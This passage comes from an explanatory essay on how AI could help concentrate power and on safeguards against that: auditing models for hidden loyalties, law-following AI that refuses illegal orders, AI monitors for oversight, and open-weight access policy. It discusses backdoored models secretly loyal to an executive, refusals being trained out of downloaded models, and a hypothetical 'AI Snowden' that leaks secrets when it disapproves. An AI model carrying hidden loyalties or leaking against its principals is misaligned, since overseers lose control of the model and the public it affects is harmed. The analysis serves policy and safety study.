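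AI companies could also audit their models for hidden loyalties. Forethought recommends that these audits cover the training data and code as well as the finished model. An auditor might find training examples that taught the model to treat one executive's enemies differently, even if there was no sign of this in conversations with the model. Companies would also need security strong enough to stop their own senior executives from secretly changing a model.

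Several auditors are better than one if they work differently. If three auditors each have a 50% chance of finding a hidden loyalty in a model, and their results are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 12.5%. If they all run the same test, the chance that they all miss it may stay at 50%. Companies could invite audits, and governments could require them before buying a model. Both companies and governments would need to give the auditors strong AI.

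Law-following AI would carry out lawful instructions but refuse illegal ones, whoever gave them. It could block a sudden coup by refusing an order to arrest the legislature, which would have no legal basis. It would be less effective against a leader who took control of the courts and changed the law one step at a time. It also wouldn't stop an agency from buying location data while that was legal.

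Companies could train AI to refuse to help with power grabs even when the law is unclear. Forethought particularly wants AI that does AI research to refuse to insert hidden loyalties or get around security. A human engineer might object to such an order, but that protection is lost if the company replaces its engineers with AI that wouldn't.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, takes this approach. The document describes how Claude should behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

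Barak, who works for Anthropic's rival OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, calls the constitution's treatment of the subject thoughtful. But he argues on Windows on Theory that relying on a model's character to prevent a power grab is "doomed to fail". An AI system inside a classified network sees only a small part of what is happening, whereas a human official can go home, read the news and realise what her work is for. Armies also need to know in advance what their systems will do, which is harder if a model acts on its own moral judgement.

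He considers it undemocratic for companies to build an "AI Snowden" that leaks secrets when it disapproves of a government. This objection applies more to leaking than to refusing. Claude's January 2026 constitution largely rules out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. Claude is supposed to decline to take part instead, which leaves people free to find another way to do the work.

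His point about missing context does apply to refusals. A plotter could ask one copy of a model for a list of military bases, another for a delivery schedule and a third for a speech about restoring order. None of these requests alone would reveal a coup. A model could still recognise and refuse an order to shoot protesters, and a short list of orders to refuse would be predictable enough for an army to plan around.

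Barak would rather use AI for oversight. An AI monitor could read millions of documents, so officials couldn't hide an abuse by burying it in paperwork. Its operators could also erase its memory afterwards, so it might be safe to give the monitor access to more secrets than any human inspector sees. Legislators and courts would have to set its rules and receive its reports. Oversight would fail if the president chose the monitor's instructions or the legislature ignored its findings.

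An AI model's refusal can stop an abuse immediately, whereas oversight usually catches it after it starts. There is little reason to choose only one, and Forethought recommends both. But a company can lose business by building in refusals. An appeals court accepted the risk of a refusal as a reason to exclude Anthropic's Claude from military supply chains. AI companies might keep such protections only if governments required them of every supplier.

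### Who should have access to the strongest AI?

A small group can't monopolize models that everyone can use, and open-weight models come closest to that. Their developers publish the weights, which are the numbers that make a model work, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. No company or government can later cut off people who have downloaded the model. This depends on developers choosing to publish the weights and governments letting them.

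Vincent and colleagues give two reasons why open models might not spread power very far. The best closed models may stay ahead, and people need money to profit from open ones. A local newspaper and a large company could download the same model, but the newspaper might only be able to afford to run ten copies, while the company could run a million.

Buying from several suppliers keeps a government from depending on one company. Forethought would add a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Hadshar also suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, so that no one government controls all the computing power. These measures give the public nothing directly, and they fail if the suppliers merge or all agree to build AI that obeys one leader.

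Giving strong AI to courts, legislators and journalists would help them keep up with a government that already uses it. For example, a legislative committee could check every surveillance contract instead of a small sample. Legislatures and courts would have to pay for the systems and learn to use them, and companies would have to offer access on fair terms. But AI can't read records the government refuses to hand over, so the committee would also need the power to demand documents and the will to use that power.

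All of this conflicts with efforts to keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals and terrorists. Suppose a model could help someone create a pandemic, and one person in 10 million would want to. If a billion people had access to the model, about 100 of them would want to use it that way. If only 1,000 officials had access, probably none of them would, but they would have an advantage over everyone else.

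The best compromise may depend on the danger. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in computer security, because it can find and fix weaknesses cheaply, including for hospitals that can't afford security staff. That is a reason to allow wide access, perhaps after giving defenders a head start. He is less sure about biological weapons, where he sees restrictions as a way to gain time for better vaccines, virus detection and checks on people who order DNA.

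Hadshar proposes sharing the best AI capabilities widely when that is safe, and with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors, when it isn't. This seems better than sharing everything widely or limiting access to the government or the developer, because a dangerous model would still have independent users who could notice if either misused it. But somebody has to decide which bodies to trust, and a government could choose ones that are loyal to it.

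Open-weight models make this conflict worse. A company can watch for attacks on its own service, fix weaknesses and ban users, but it can't do this for a model running on someone else's computer. People can also train many of the refusals out of a downloaded model. Publishing weaker models while limiting access to the most dangerous ones would reduce the risk, but it would also leave the public some way behind the people with access to them.

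Monitoring would let companies offer strong models to more people, but it would reduce users' privacy somewhat. Barak suggests having AI monitors check conversations for signs of serious attacks, with strict rules about what they may report and no human access to the data. If somebody changed the rules, the same system could be used to look for dissent, so users would need independent inspectors to check what it was looking for.

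### When oversight gives a government more power

Companies need outside checks too. Amodei wants qualified outside testers to examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. Outside testing would make it harder for a company to hide dangerous systems, but none of the four dangers clearly covers a model's hidden loyalty to the company's own leaders.

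Officials who can block a model can use that power to punish the company that made it. They could delay a company that had criticised the president and quickly approve a competitor that agreed to build loyal AI. Hadshar warns that stronger oversight of companies can make it easier for government officials to seize power. This concern is not only theoretical, because the government has already tried to punish Anthropic.

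Amodei would limit the power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. It would help if the testers were independent, officials had to publish their reasons, and a court could quickly overturn a decision. A legislature should also be able to see the evidence, even if it is classified, because a government could otherwise use national security as a pretext for a political decision.

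Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. Safeguards that can be changed only with several parties' consent would last longer. A president can cancel an executive order alone but needs Congress to repeal a law. Removing safeguards also takes time and attracts attention, so opponents could notice while they can still act.

### What had become law by December 2026

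The state laws that Anthropic supported in California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced AI to disclose how they manage serious risks and to report safety incidents. California's law also protects employees who report certain dangers. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws could help outsiders notice a dangerous model, but they don't redistribute income or restrict federal surveillance. The White House accord adds only voluntary promises from the companies.

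The European Union has gone further in limiting some uses of AI. Since February 2025 it has banned certain kinds of social scoring and restricted police use of live facial recognition in public places. But its AI law doesn't cover military or national security uses, which would most help a government preparing to hold on to power.

Montana passed a law in 2025 that stops state and local agencies from buying certain personal data without a warrant. The US House of Representatives passed a similar bill for federal agencies in April 2024, but the Senate did not pass it.

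Growiec and colleagues reported in September 2026 that no country had a permanent basic income. The United States has a very small version of universal capital. Under a 2025 law, the government gives each American child born from 2025 to 2028 an account with $1,000 invested in funds that hold shares in American companies. Even if the money grew by 18% a year, a child would have only about $20,000 at 18, slightly more than one year of the basic income in the example. Adults who lose their jobs to AI before then get nothing from it.
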